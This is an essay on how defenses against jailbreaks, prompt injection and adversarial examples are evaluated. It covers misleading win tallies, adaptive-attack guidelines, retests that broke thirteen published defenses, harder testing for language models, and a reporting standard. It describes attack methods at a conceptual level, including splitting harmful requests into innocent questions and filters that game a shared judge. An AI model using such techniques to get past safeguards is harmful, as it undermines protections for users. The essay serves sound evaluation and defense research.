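The cells in a real table are usually related. Three benchmarks may contain similar requests, and a defense that works for a model on one of them will probably work for it on the others. In the extreme case, a model's three benchmarks always agree, and the 12 cells contain only four independent results. A useless defense then wins all 12 cells with probability $1/2^4$, or 1 in 16, compared with 1 in 4,096 if the cells were independent. It also has a 31% chance of winning on at least three of the four models, which the paper could report as at least 9 wins out of 12.

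Real benchmarks agree less often than that. If the differences on any two of a model's $B$ benchmarks have a correlation of $\rho$, and different models are independent, the average over $N$ cells is about as precise as an average over

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(B-1)\rho}$$

independent cells. With three benchmarks and $\rho=0.5$, the 12 cells are worth six. Adding a fourth benchmark of the same kind would bring the table to 16 cells but raise the effective number only to 6.4.

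Demšar's tests assume that the data sets are independent. That assumption is easier to defend for a collection of medical and botanical data sets than for three lists of harmful requests.

### Eleven small wins and one large loss

Suppose the defense lowers the ASR by 1 point in 11 cells and raises it by 40 points in the last. The tally is 11 to 1, but on average the defense makes the ASR worse by

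$$\frac{40-11\times 1}{12}\approx 2.4\text{ points}$$

The signed-rank test doesn't solve the problem. The large loss gets rank 12 and the small wins share an average rank of 6, so the rank sums are 66 to 12 in the defense's favor. A result at least that lopsided has about a 3% chance of occurring if the defense makes no difference. The result would be the same if the loss were only 2 points, because the test ranks the differences by size and ignores how far apart they are.

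An attacker who can choose among the cells will choose the one where the defense lost. Attackers can usually choose when the cells are different attacks on the same system, but they often can't when the cells are different models, because the company picks the model its chatbot runs on. In that case, the 40-point loss is a severe problem, but only for companies that use that model.

*PIArena* (2026), a platform for testing prompt injection, includes a case where the defense with more wins also has the worst failure. On one question-answering dataset, three attacks had success rates of 0%, 2% and 82% against a defense called PISanitizer, and 11%, 7% and 5% against another called DataFilter. PISanitizer wins on two of the three attacks, but an attacker who chooses the most effective one succeeds 82% of the time against PISanitizer and 11% of the time against DataFilter. However, DataFilter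 also lowers the model's score on the ordinary task from 0.54 to 0.40 when there is no attack.

A defense that wins every comparison can also leave a serious weakness. In a table by Luo and Han, one combination of defenses lowers the success rate of all five attacks tested on a model, with an average relative reduction of 84.8%. Three of the attacks fall to zero, but a fourth still succeeds 57% of the time, down from 92%.

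Averages can hide losses as well. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of prompt injection against AI agents, reports that a defense that transforms the input lowered the average attack success rate by 16.3 points but raised the rate on two of the models, by 2.5 and 4.9 points.

### Ties, and which cells to count

Ties let authors choose between several ways to count wins. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) tests the prompting defense Spotlighting on DeepSeek V3.1 against seven kinds of prompt injection. The ASR with Spotlighting is lower than with no defense for four kinds, the same for two and higher for one. A paper could truthfully report four wins out of seven, four out of five if it drops the ties, or "as good or better in six of seven". Demšar's rule of splitting ties gives five out of seven. None of these counts shows how little the overall ASR fell, from 23.2% to 22.1%.

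The team also chooses which models appear in the table. Suppose it tests a useless defense on six models with three benchmarks each, then publishes only the four models with the most wins. If each of the 18 results is an independent coin flip, this selection raises the chance of at least 8 wins in the 12 published results from 19% to 54%, and the chance of at least 10 from 2% to 11%. The team may have a plausible reason for dropping each model, as the team in the invented filter example did for Model C.

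In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) measured how much the choice of tasks can affect a ranking. They took the scores of about 55 language models on the eight tasks of SuperGLUE, a test of language understanding. Across the 70 ways to choose four of the eight tasks, six different models came first. Many of the models were variants of the same design, so some of the leads may have been very small. A defense that leads by 30 points on every benchmark would stay first whichever benchmarks were chosen.

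In fields without a standard benchmark, researchers can pick tasks that suit their method, perhaps without realizing it. Dehghani and colleagues call this "rigging the lottery". For instance, papers on playing Atari games have used different numbers of games and different rules for when a game ends.

The choice of benchmark can also reverse a safety result. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on grade-school math. It gave harmful replies much less often than the original model on the benchmark SORRY-Bench, but more often on part of another benchmark, BeaverTails. Researchers who used only one of these benchmarks would conclude that the math training had made the model either safer or more dangerous, depending on which one they chose.

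Picking tasks at random removes the authors' bias, but the results still depend on which tasks happen to be drawn. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) found that rankings based on random subsets of tasks usually resembled the full ranking, but in the worst case their correlation with it was only 0.54. Choosing tasks of medium difficulty kept the correlation at 0.87 or higher.

### The case for tallies

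Demšar objects to averages because error rates on unrelated problems may not be comparable, and because one extreme result can outweigh all the others. In Dehghani and colleagues' Atari example, a few games dominate the average because programs score orders of magnitude higher than people on them. A tally of wins counts every game equally. It also lets researchers combine an attack success rate with a harmfulness score from 0 to 1 without deciding how many points of one equal a point of the other.

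Tallies can also be hard to manipulate. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many of a benchmark's tasks a developer would have to train a model on to put it at the top of the leaderboard. On a suite of 24 reasoning tasks with 4,507 models, the median was 13 tasks if the leaderboard ranked models by average score and 22 if it ranked them by mean win rate (the share of rivals a model beats on a task, averaged over tasks).

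That result gives little support to a tally of wins against a single baseline. The study's rule that most resembles such a tally is pairwise majority, which ranks one model above another if it wins on more tasks. Its median was only 12 tasks. The study also concerns training on the test questions, but a team can inflate either kind of tally by tuning every cell or dropping a model.

The mean win rate is another form of the average rank, which Demšar recommends for comparing several methods. If a method's average rank among $M$ methods is $\bar r$, *fev-bench* (2025), a forecasting benchmark, shows that its mean win rate is

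$$W=1-\frac{\bar r-1}{M-1}$$

so the two always produce the same order. They preserve more information than a count of first places. Among the models that Dehghani and colleagues compared on a benchmark for long texts, the one with the best overall score was never first on any of the five individual tasks they list. Counting only first places would have given it zero.

Demšar's dislike of extreme results makes sense for choosing a general-purpose classifier, because people usually want one that does well on as many problems as possible. But in security, the extreme result may be the attack that works. The argument that scores are on incomparable scales is also weaker for ASRs, since most run from 0% to 100%, although a percentage point matters less for dating advice than for weapons.

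### Intervals, related cells and the worst cell

The simplest alternative is to report the difference in each cell and the average difference with an interval. For $n$ independent cells with average difference $\bar d$ and standard deviation $s$, the 95% interval is $\bar d\pm t\,s/\sqrt{n}$, where $t$ is about 2.2 for 12 cells. In the example with eleven small wins, the interval runs from 9.9 points worse to 5.1 points better. The formula assumes roughly normal differences, which these aren't, but an interval this wide still shows that 11 wins to 1 is not a clear victory.

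If the cells are related, the analysis has to include the relationship. One way is to write the difference for model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

$$d_{mb}=\mu+\alpha_m+\beta_b+\varepsilon_{mb}$$

where $\mu$ is the average effect, $\alpha_m$ and $\beta_b$ are what is peculiar to the model and the benchmark, and $\varepsilon_{mb}$ is noise. With $M$ models and $B$ benchmarks, the variance of the average is

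$$\frac{\sigma_\alpha^2}{M}+\frac{\sigma_\beta^2}{B}+\frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{MB}$$

Suppose the effect varies by 10 points between models and 5 between benchmarks, with 5.7 points of noise per cell. The standard error of the average over the 12 cells is then 6.0 points. Treating the cells as independent would give about 3.6. Running more prompts reduces only the noise within each cell, so a team that wants to claim its defense works on models in general needs to test more models.

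Benavoli, Corani and colleagues (2016), in *Time for a Change*, propose Bayesian methods, which estimate how probable it is that one method is better by a margin that matters. The researcher first sets a region of practical equivalence, such as differences of up to 1 point. The Bayesian sign test then counts the data sets on which the method is worse ($n_l$), equivalent ($n_e$) or better ($n_r$), and estimates the corresponding shares among data sets of the same kind:

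$$(\theta_l,\theta_e,\theta_r)\sim\mathrm{Dirichlet}(n_l,\;n_e+s,\;n_r)$$

The Dirichlet is a probability distribution over shares that add up to 1, and $s$ is a small prior weight, which here goes on equivalence. With a 1-point region, all eleven small wins in the example would count as equivalent.

Benavoli and colleagues compared two versions of a decision-tree program on 54 data sets. The ordinary signed-rank test found a highly significant difference (p < 0.001). Their Bayesian signed-rank test, which treated differences within 1 point as practically equivalent, put the probability that the two versions were equivalent at almost 100%. They also describe a hierarchical model that gives each data set its own uncertainty, so noisy results count for less. But this model treats the data sets as independent draws, so a table of related safety benchmarks would still need terms like $\alpha_m$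 and $\beta_b$. Researchers can also choose how large a difference to treat as equivalent after seeing the results.

The worst cell is the natural summary when the attacker can choose, but the winner's curse inflates its measured ASR. If 12 cells all have a true ASR of 20% and a standard error of 4 points, the worst will show about 26.5%. With three cells it would show about 23.4%, so a team that tests more widely will report a worse result for the same defense. Rerunning the worst cell with new prompts removes this bias. The worst cell can also understate what an attacker can achieve, since an attacker may combine several attacks, as Maple and colleagues did with the PAIR templates.

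### Six models, recounted

In their study of side effects, Zhang and colleagues report results for 65 of the 66 combinations of 11 defenses and six models, so readers can count the wins themselves. With no defense, the models answered between 7.5% (Llama) and 31.5% (Phi) of unsafe requests. The intervals in the table treat the six models as a sample of similar models.

| Defense | Models improved | Average reduction, points (95% interval) | Least favorable change, points | Highest share still answered |
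|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Defend | 6 of 6 | 16.3 (6.1 to 26.5) | 6.0 lower | 8.5% |
| SmoothLLM | 6 of 6 | 1.7 (−0.1 to 3.4) | 0.1 lower | 28.1% |
| PPL | 6 of 6 | 0.9 (−0.4 to 2.3) | 0.1 lower | 28.0% |
| Intention Analysis | 5 of 6 | 8.8 (−1.3 to 18.8) | 3.9 higher | 15.0% |
| PriorityGoal | 3 of 6 | 5.0 (−11.2 to 21.1) | 18.1 higher | 25.6% |

Self-Defend ranks first on every summary, though it badly damages some models' usefulness. The order of the others depends on the summary. PPL wins on all six models, which passes the sign test (a sweep in either direction has a 3% probability by chance), while Intention Analysis wins on five, which does not (22%). But when the two are compared directly, Intention Analysis beats PPL on five of the six models. Intention Analysis has a wide interval because its effect varies so much between models. That variation matters to someone using a seventh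 model, but someone using Phi can rely on the result for Phi, where Intention Analysis cut the share answered from 31.5% to 7.0%.

Two of PPL's wins are probably ties. The share of unsafe requests answered fell from 18.09% without a defense to 18.00% with PPL on DeepSeek, and from 11.06% to 11.00% on Gemma. The paper reports 250 unsafe requests, but the percentages fit about 200. The DeepSeek figures match 36 answers out of 199 without a defense and 36 out of 200 with PPL, and the Gemma figures match 22 out of 199 and 22 out of 200. The apparent improvement would come from one missing reply in each baseline run. With these ties split evenly, PPL has five wins out of six and no longer passes the sign test. Over all six models, the percentages imply that PPL reduced the number of unsafe requests answered from 222 to 211, while Intention Analysis reduced it to 117.

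The coin-flip assumption was wrong for PPL because a filter that only blocks requests can't make a model answer more of them, apart from random variation between runs. It should therefore win or tie in every cell. A filter that blocked one request in ten at random would probably also have won every cell.

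## What do the guidelines for attacking one's own defense ask, and why do papers that follow them still fail?

The guidelines ask researchers to design attacks against their own defense, called adaptive attacks, and to check that these attacks work properly. Defenses tested this way still fail because researchers often reuse an attack that beat an earlier defense, or stop improving their own attack too early. In 2020, critics defeated 13 defenses from leading conferences, although most of the original papers had included adaptive attacks.

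### What the 2019 guide asks for

Carlini and colleagues begin with the threat model, because nobody can test a defense's claim without one. The claim that a model is "robust to adversarial examples" is trivially false if the attacker may replace the whole image. But one good experiment could refute the claim that a model classifies half of all images correctly when the attacker changes each pixel by at most 3% of its range.

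Next, authors should design adaptive attacks by asking what could defeat this particular defense and then trying it. Running well-known attacks at their default settings isn't enough, because other researchers chose those settings to beat older defenses. A team that trained its model against one attack also needs to test it against different ones, and several near-copies of the same attack add little.

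The guide also corrects a misuse of earlier work. When Carlini and Wagner retested ten detectors in 2017, they included an attacker who didn't know a detector existed, but only to show that some detectors failed even then. They regret not making this clear and discourage researchers from citing that paper to justify testing against uninformed attackers.

Perhaps the hardest part of following the guidelines is the change of attitude, because people who have worked hard on a defense must then try just as hard to show that it doesn't work. Attacks often fail because someone applied them wrongly, and in a results table this looks the same as a good defense.

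### Checking that the attack works

The guide lists checks that can expose such mistakes, most of which rest on simple logic. Let $A_\epsilon(x)$ be the set of pictures that an attacker can make from $x$ by moving each pixel by at most $\epsilon$. Raising the limit to $\epsilon'$ only adds pictures to the set, so

$$\max_{x'\in A_{\epsilon}(x)}L(f(x'),y)\;\le\;\max_{x'\in A_{\epsilon'}(x)}L(f(x'),y)$$

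A perfect attack would therefore never do worse with a larger limit. If a real attack does worse, its search is missing pictures that would have worked. The table lists this check and five others.

| What should happen | Likely problem if it doesn't |
|---|---|
| Allowing larger changes never lowers the success rate | The search is missing successful attacks |
| With no limit on the change, the attack always succeeds | The attack contains a mistake |
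| Doubling the number of steps adds no successes | The attack stopped too early |
| A many-step attack beats a single-step one | The many-step attack has a bug or a bad step size |
| Attacks that use the gradient beat attacks that don't | The defense is hiding the gradient |
| The attack succeeds on a similar model without the defense | Something other than the defense is stopping the attack |

An attacker with no limit on how much they can change a picture can replace a cat with a dog, so anything short of 100% success means the attack is broken. A gradient-free attack uses only the model's answers, so if it succeeds more often than one that uses gradients, the defense is probably obfuscating its gradients. Carlini and colleagues advise comparing the two attacks picture by picture, since an average can hide the cases in which only the weaker attack succeeded.

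The guidelines also warn against following their list blindly. The checks can show that a test went wrong, but a useless defense could pass them all. For example, one check compares gradient-based attacks with gradient-free ones, and a defense that adds randomness can defeat both, which makes the comparison uninformative. Some of the strongest defenses known in 2019 also didn't meet every item.

### Thirteen more defenses

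In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues asked whether better testing had led to better defenses. They reported that the share of defenses tested with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in the 2017 retest to a third in 2018 and "nearly all" by 2020. "Nearly all" is generous, because they also note that three of the 13 papers they examined contained no explicit adaptive analysis.

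"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" covers 13 defenses that had appeared at three leading machine learning conferences and that each illustrated a different idea. The paper reports every defense initially selected, so it didn't drop any that held up. But the 13 were chosen for variety, so the result is not a failure rate for all defenses of the time. When contacted, every defense's team but one replied and acknowledged that the attacks worked.

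The table shows accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 for four of the defenses. The attacker's limit was smaller for ensemble diversity than for the others, so the rows are not comparable.

| Defense | Original paper | Retest | Main flaw in the original test |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners Take All, with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% | No gradient-free attacks run directly on the model |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% | Unstable arithmetic ruined the gradient |
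| Ensemble diversity | 48.4% | 0% | The attack stopped after ten steps |
| Mixup Inference | about 57% | 43.9% | The attack handled randomness badly |

Some of the original results had already failed the 2019 checks. The paper on error-correcting codes reported nearly 40% accuracy when an attacker could change each pixel by up to half its range. Changes that large can turn any picture plain gray, so no classifier can beat random guessing, which gives 10% with ten classes. The paper plotted accuracy against the size of the change and took the falling curve as crucial evidence that the defense was *not* hiding gradients. In a paper on detecting attacks on speech recognition, an attack with no limit on the added noise still failed some of the time. The attack in the retest fooled that detector every time, and the median change it needed was only slightly larger than without the defense (46 instead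 of 41, on a scale of 65,536).

The ensemble diversity retest shows how much a defense's measured accuracy depends on the attack's settings. Tramèr and colleagues started from the original paper's code and made the attack's steps three times as large, which cut accuracy from 48% to 26%. Accuracy fell to 20% with 50 steps and to 10% with 250. More steps made no further difference, so an author who relied on the doubling check could reasonably have stopped and reported 10%. But running the attack three times per picture lowered accuracy to 7%, a quite different attack lowered it to 5%, and repeating that second attack lowered it to zero.

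### Adapted to the wrong defense

All of these breaks used known techniques, so Tramèr and colleagues blame the defense authors' methods rather than a lack of tools. Many defense authors had reused an "adaptive" attack from a paper that broke an earlier defense, without working out what attack their own defense required. Tramèr and colleagues think earlier retests may have encouraged this by showing only the final, successful attack and not how the critics found it. So for each defense, Tramèr and colleagues also describe their own first guesses and failed attempts.

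A common mistake was to give the attack the wrong goal. An attack searches for the input that maximizes some quantity, and if that quantity doesn't track success, even a perfect search can fail. One of the 13 defenses, The Odds are Odd, detects altered pictures by adding noise and checking how much the model's scores change. The standard attack makes the model as confident as possible in a wrong answer, and this unusual confidence reveals that the picture was altered. Tramèr and colleagues instead made the model's scores resemble those for an ordinary picture from another class, and averaged over the noise. The original paper claimed that the detector caught 71.4% of attacks, but it caught none of these.

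### Following one case: Mixup Inference

Mixup Inference blends each incoming picture with other pictures before classifying it. In the version that the retest examined, the system picks 15 random pictures $s_k$ from other classes, mixes each with the input $x$, and averages the model's scores $z$:

$$\hat z(x)=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{k=1}^{15} z\big(0.6\,x+0.4\,s_k\big)$$

Blending shrinks the attacker's change to 60% of its size. It was also meant to move the picture far enough to leave the region where the change has any effect.

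Without the defense, the model classified 42.5% of pictures correctly under attack. With it, the reported accuracy was 63.4% against an attacker who ignored the defense and about 57% against one who adapted to it. Even under the adaptive attack, the defense appeared to add roughly 15 points. But an attacker who knows the defense should usually do much better than one who doesn't, so the small gap between 63.4% and 57% was a warning sign.

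In the code, the adaptive attack altered the same picture several times and averaged the finished results. Each result came from an attack that couldn't handle the blending, so averaging them didn't help much. The paper's appendix describes a more sensible attack, which averages over several blends while estimating the gradient, but the code didn't use it.

Tramèr and colleagues put the blending inside the attack. At each of 50 steps they drew new pictures to mix in and followed the gradient of the whole defended system,

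$$\nabla_x\,L\big(\hat z(x),\,y\big)$$

Accuracy fell to 43.9%, only 1.4 points above the undefended model's. The researchers who ran the attack didn't repeat it, because the blending means it takes a lot of computation, but they expected more repetitions to lower the figure. So a paper can truthfully report an adaptive attack that accounts for the randomness and still be wrong about almost all of its defense's benefit.

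### The same attack for everyone

Another remedy is to give authors less to decide. In 2020, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that researchers can run without hand tuning. Three use the gradient and one doesn't. A picture counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it, so the share of broken pictures is calculated the same way as Union Coverage. Carlini and colleagues also recommend counting this way. If one attack breaks half the pictures and a second breaks the other half, the accuracy is 0%, though each attack alone would give 50%.

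The RobustBench leaderboard ranks image defenses mainly by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Defenses in the same ranking face the same attacks with the same limit on the attacker, so nobody can move up by stopping the attack after ten steps. Scores have risen, but slowly. The version of adversarial training that survived the 2018 retest scored 47% on CIFAR-10, and in 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reported 74% under AutoAttack with the same limit on pixel changes. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) reported that the only defenses nobody had circumvented were adversarial training, its variants, and less robust defenses that come with a mathematical proof.

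A fixed set of attacks can still miss weaknesses specific to a new defense. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) warns that defenses that only obfuscate gradients can score well on standard measures. To limit this problem, RobustBench mostly restricts its rankings to ordinary, non-random classifiers with usable gradients, and it can lower an entry's score when somebody finds a better attack. A good AutoAttack score is a sensible minimum for such classifiers, but a defense that adds noise or rejects suspicious inputs needs attacks designed for it.

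Tramèr and colleagues had insisted that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) proposes a compromise in which a program searches combinations of standard attack components for one that suits the defense. Since Tramèr and colleagues broke all 13 defenses with familiar techniques, such a search could plausibly find some of the same attacks if it included the right components. It is less likely to find an attack that depends on noticing an oddity in the code.

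### Why language models are harder to test

Much of the 2019 advice assumes that a tester can measure how far a picture has changed and follow a gradient to change it further. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that neither assumption suits language models. Text comes in separate words, so a tester can't alter it by a tiny amount, and gradient-guided searches do little better than random guessing. People still find many of the best attacks by hand. (Two of the paper's four authors, Carlini and Tramèr, also worked on the 2020 retest.)

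This weakens two of the checks. A gradient-free attack that beats a gradient-based one is normal for a language model, so it no longer suggests that the defense obscures gradients. Testing with an unlimited attack is also less useful, because jailbreak tests seldom limit the attacker's wording anyway. An attacker could ask the model to repeat a harmful text, but that reveals no new weakness.

The checks on effort still apply. More attempts at the same goals should never reduce the number achieved, and an adaptive attacker should do at least as well as a static one. In the test of Progent, the adaptive attacker did worse.

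Success is also harder to define, because somebody has to judge whether a reply is harmful, whereas a misclassified picture is plainly wrong. An earlier version of the paper, *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, describes an extreme case in which a defense uses the same judge model as the test and blocks every reply the judge flags. The defense would get a perfect score even though every harmful reply the judge misses would still reach the attacker. The same problem arises in a milder form whenever a filter and a judge have learned from similar data.

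Rando and colleagues add that companies often update commercial models without announcing it, so a critic may not be testing the system evaluated in the original paper.

They also respond to the view that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial images, because a model only has to avoid certain outputs and doesn't have to answer every input correctly. They reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions. Another opposing view is that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. They accept that this may generally be true, but argue that it mostly reflects better average behavior, with little improvement in the worst case. This position is weaker than the claim in the current version's full title that the field "Is Not Making Any Progress".

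### Are AI attackers making retests cheaper?

Retests are scarce partly because they take so much work. Carlini and colleagues counted about one paper that re-evaluated existing defenses for every ten that proposed new ones. In the 2018 retest, rebuilding the defenses took five times as long as attacking them. An AI agent that could get other people's code running would therefore save critics a lot of time, even if it never invented an attack.

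There is better evidence that AI can take over the repetitive part of the attack. One of the searches in the 2025 retest already used a language model, though people still chose the methods. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li let language models attack other language models in 21 scenarios. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could read earlier replies and change its approach. Between 0% and 1% of attacks succeeded in the first round, and between 8.3% and 19.0% succeeded within 15 rounds.

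That increase doesn't show how much the attackers learned. The defending model had no memory of earlier rounds, so each round was also a new try. If every try independently had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 15 tries would succeed 14% of the time without any learning. A fairer comparison would give a static attacker 15 different prompts. Three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best single one. Critics who can run several models should probably do so, although some of that gain comes from making more attempts.

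But Jain and colleagues tested models, not defenses from published papers. Their results make it likely that retests will take fewer resources, but they don't show that an agent could have found the flaw in the Mixup Inference test.

### What a failed attack proves

Suppose an attack fails in all of $n$ independent trials. The highest true success rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result is the $p$ at which a run of $n$ failures would have a 5% chance:

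$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

For 100 trials, the limit is about 3%. The Wilson interval given earlier for the same result ends at 3.7% because it is two-sided and uses an approximation. If every try had a 3% chance of success, a persistent attacker would probably succeed within 23 tries.

The limit also shrinks more slowly than $3/n$ if the trials resemble each other. If 100 prompts come from ten templates with ten variants each, and results within a template have a correlation of 0.1, the prompts carry about as much information as 53 independent ones, and the limit rises to roughly 5.5%.

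Above all, the limit applies only to the attack that was tested, with the same kind of prompts and the same judge. In the 2025 retest, the static attack failed against PIGuard in all of its about 80 attempts, which puts the limit on its success rate below 4%, but the search attack usually succeeded.

### How far one result should move belief

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how much a clean result should change somebody's mind. Suppose a model gives harmful replies either at a worrying rate $p_u$ or at half that rate, $p_s$. After $n$ prompts without a harmful reply, the odds in favor of the worrying rate are the earlier odds multiplied by

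$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n$$

The table applies this formula to a reader who starts out thinking the two rates are equally likely. It shows the probability the reader should still give to the higher rate. AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight test suites Kaur reviewed has 2,100.

| Rates compared | After 100 clean prompts | After 520 | After 2,100 |
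|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or 0.5% | 38% | 7% | under 0.01% |
| 0.1% or 0.05% | 49% | 44% | 26% |
| 0.01% or 0.005% | 50% | 49% | 47% |

A benchmark of ordinary size therefore provides useful evidence about common failures but almost none about rare ones. Shifting the odds tenfold takes 458 prompts without a failure when the worrying rate is 1%, but 46,049 when it is 0.01%. These numbers come from comparing each rate with half that rate, and distinguishing a rate of 1% from one close to zero would take fewer prompts. Kaur concludes that for rare and catastrophic harms, developers should look for other kinds of evidence instead of building ever larger benchmarks.

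Kaur also argues that for common harms a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure, which is easy to misread. With 520 prompts, a rate of 1% would produce about five harmful replies on average, and a rate of 0.5% about three. Exactly one harmful reply therefore also favors the lower rate, though less strongly than none does. For a single failure to favor the higher rate and still be weaker evidence than a clean result, the higher rate must be between about 0.13% and 0.27%, with the lower rate again half of it. Separately from the question of rate, a harmful reply that others can reproduce shows that the model is capable of giving one.

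In an adaptive attack, an expert who sends 100 prompts, each based on the last reply, has run one trial, not 100. To repeat the trial, someone has to start again without knowing what happened the first time. One such campaign can still be strong evidence. If a skilled attacker would break a weak defense 90% of the time and a strong one 10% of the time, a single failed campaign cuts the odds that the defense is weak by a factor of nine. If the attacker would break the strong defense 85% of the time, a failed campaign cuts those odds by only a third.

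Those percentages are illustrations, and Kaur acknowledges that the real ones are hard to estimate. Estimating the first requires a positive control, which here means a model already known to be vulnerable. The guide similarly advises trying new attacks on defenses that others have already broken. A team that skips this step can't tell whether its attack failed because the defense is strong or because the team lacks skill.

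### Does adaptive testing ever end?

Defense authors can fairly object that these demands have no limit, since a critic can always ask for one more attack. Carlini and colleagues do want authors to imagine an "infinitely thorough" adversary. A proof of robustness would settle the question, but existing proofs cover only specific images and small changes to them, and the best defenses without proofs often appear far more robust than those with proofs.

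Authors can still reasonably stop once more steps and restarts add no successes, the attack works on a control, and they have tried every weakness that they or their colleagues can think of. They can then report how much effort this took, just as a safe's rating specifies the tools and minutes. The limit on effort has to be realistic. Carlini and colleagues point out that hardly any real attacker could run 100 steps of gradient descent but not 1,000, so a defense that holds only against the shorter attack isn't very useful.

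Ranking defenses is a more serious difficulty. If one attack cuts defense A to 40% accuracy and a different attack cuts defense B to 50%, B may be the better defense, or A may have faced a stronger attack. Carlini and colleagues recommend running all the attacks on both defenses under the same threat model and counting each defense's worst result on each image. They also want later papers to use the lowest accuracy anyone has found for a defense. If a retest has cut a defense's accuracy from 99% to 80%, a new defense should be compared with the 80%. But some attacks work on only one defense, so any ranking can change when somebody finds a better attack.

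There may be no single ranking of how well language models resist attacks. Jain and colleagues found similar overall attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.6 (8.3%) and GPT-5.4 (11.1%), but in one scenario attacks succeeded 60% of the time against Claude and 7% against GPT-5.4. Across the 21 scenarios, the rankings of the defending models agreed only weakly (0.21 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Rando and colleagues suggest that researchers who want to measure scientific progress should work on narrower problems with exact rules, such as jailbreaks that are allowed to add only a prefix of fixed length. Researchers could then agree on which defense performed best, though that defense might still fail against ordinary jailbreaks.

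## What should an honest comparison of defenses report?

In an honest comparison, researchers state their main metric and their rule for choosing settings before the test, tune rival defenses as hard as the new one, and report every result. Much of this requires little more than careful record-keeping, but repeated training runs, strong attacks and a retest by outsiders require substantial resources.

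### A reporting standard

| What to report | Bias it removes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| A main metric and a rule for choosing settings, both named before the test | Picking whichever metric or setting came out best | A bad choice stays in the paper |
| Every setting tried, with its result | A hidden best of ten | Record-keeping and a long appendix |
| Equal tuning effort for rival defenses | Beating a rival that nobody tuned | Another round of tuning for each rival |
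| Results on held-out prompts, attacks and models | Luck with the tuning prompts, and overfitting to known attacks | New test material, which wears out with reuse |
| Several training seeds, with intervals | Mistaking a lucky run for an improvement | Three seeds triple the final training |
| The attempt budget, and results at more than one budget | Comparing rates that count attempts differently | More queries |
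| Utility, with defenses compared at the same level | Looking safe by refusing more | Extra tests on harmless requests |
| The whole table, including dropped models | Choosing the cells, and win tallies that hide large losses | A less tidy story |
| Code, weights and attack outputs | Mistakes that no reader could find | Trade secrets, and some help to attackers |
| A retest by outsiders | The authors' blind spots and their interest in the result | Other people's time, and delay |

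No single item is enough. An interval around the best of ten results is still centered on an estimate that is too favorable, and testing on held-out prompts doesn't correct for running a rival defense at its default settings.

A team that names a metric in advance can still add a better one if the first turns out to be useless, as long as it reports both and says when it switched. Attack papers need to be equally open about their configurations, so that readers can calculate measures such as Union Coverage.

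Releasing attack outputs is the most disputed item. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), a public benchmark for jailbreaks, publishes working attack prompts and the models' replies. Its creators showed them to leading AI companies first. They argue that most attack code is already public, that search engines turn up most of the same information, and that developers can train models on the prompts. The search engine argument was stronger in 2024, when models could add less to what a search finds. For the most dangerous topics, a team could share the outputs only with people who want to check the result.

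### One experiment, reported twice

Suppose, with invented numbers throughout, that a team has developed a new training defense. For each of four models, the team trains ten versions of the defense with different settings. It tests every version on three benchmarks of 100 prompts, with one attempt per prompt from a published jailbreak collection, and keeps the version with the lowest average attack success rate (ASR). It runs the best-known rival defense once per model, at the published settings. Each cell gives the ASR for the new defense first and the rival second.

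| Model | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15% / 21% | 18% / 19% | 14% / 22% |
| B | 17% / 20% | 13% / 18% | 19% / 17% |
| C | 16% / 23% | 17% / 21% | 15% / 18% |
| D | 18% / 19% | 14% / 22% | 20% / 18% |

The abstract reads, "Our defense beats the strongest rival in 10 of 12 settings and cuts successful attacks by 18%." The 18% is a relative reduction, from an average attack success rate of 19.8% with the rival to 16.3% with the new defense. Winning in 10 of 12 settings looks like strong evidence.

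Now the same team follows the standard. It tunes on the old prompts and collects 100 new ones per benchmark for the final test. It writes down its main metric, the share of goals that an adaptive attacker achieves within ten attempts, and its rule for choosing settings. For each model, it will take the settings that refuse at most 2% of harmless requests and use the one with the lowest ASR on the old prompts. The rival also gets ten settings per model. The team trains each chosen version with three seeds and includes Model E, which it tested the first time but left out.

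The team first reruns its original comparison on the new prompts. The new defense's average ASR rises from 16.3% to 20.1%, while the untuned rival's stays at 19.8%, so the new defense no longer leads. Luck alone could explain the original lead. The three-benchmark average has a standard error of about 2.3 points, so the best-scoring of ten equally good versions should look about 3.6 points better than it is, if their errors are independent. The team then tunes the rival, which lowers its ASR to 18.0%.

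The main test gives these results:

| Model | New defense | Rival | Difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 58% | 55% | +3 |
| B | 49% | 54% | −5 |
| C | 61% | 57% | +4 |
| D | 55% | 56% | −1 |
| E | 72% | 58% | +14 |
| Average | 59% | 56% | +3 |

The 95% interval for the average difference runs from 5.8 points in the new defense's favor to 11.8 points against it. On Model E, the gap is about 3.6 standard errors, counting only the random variation from the choice of prompts. The new abstract would read: "An adaptive attacker achieves more than half of the goals within ten attempts against either defense. We found no clear difference between the defenses on average, but ours did much worse on one of the five models."

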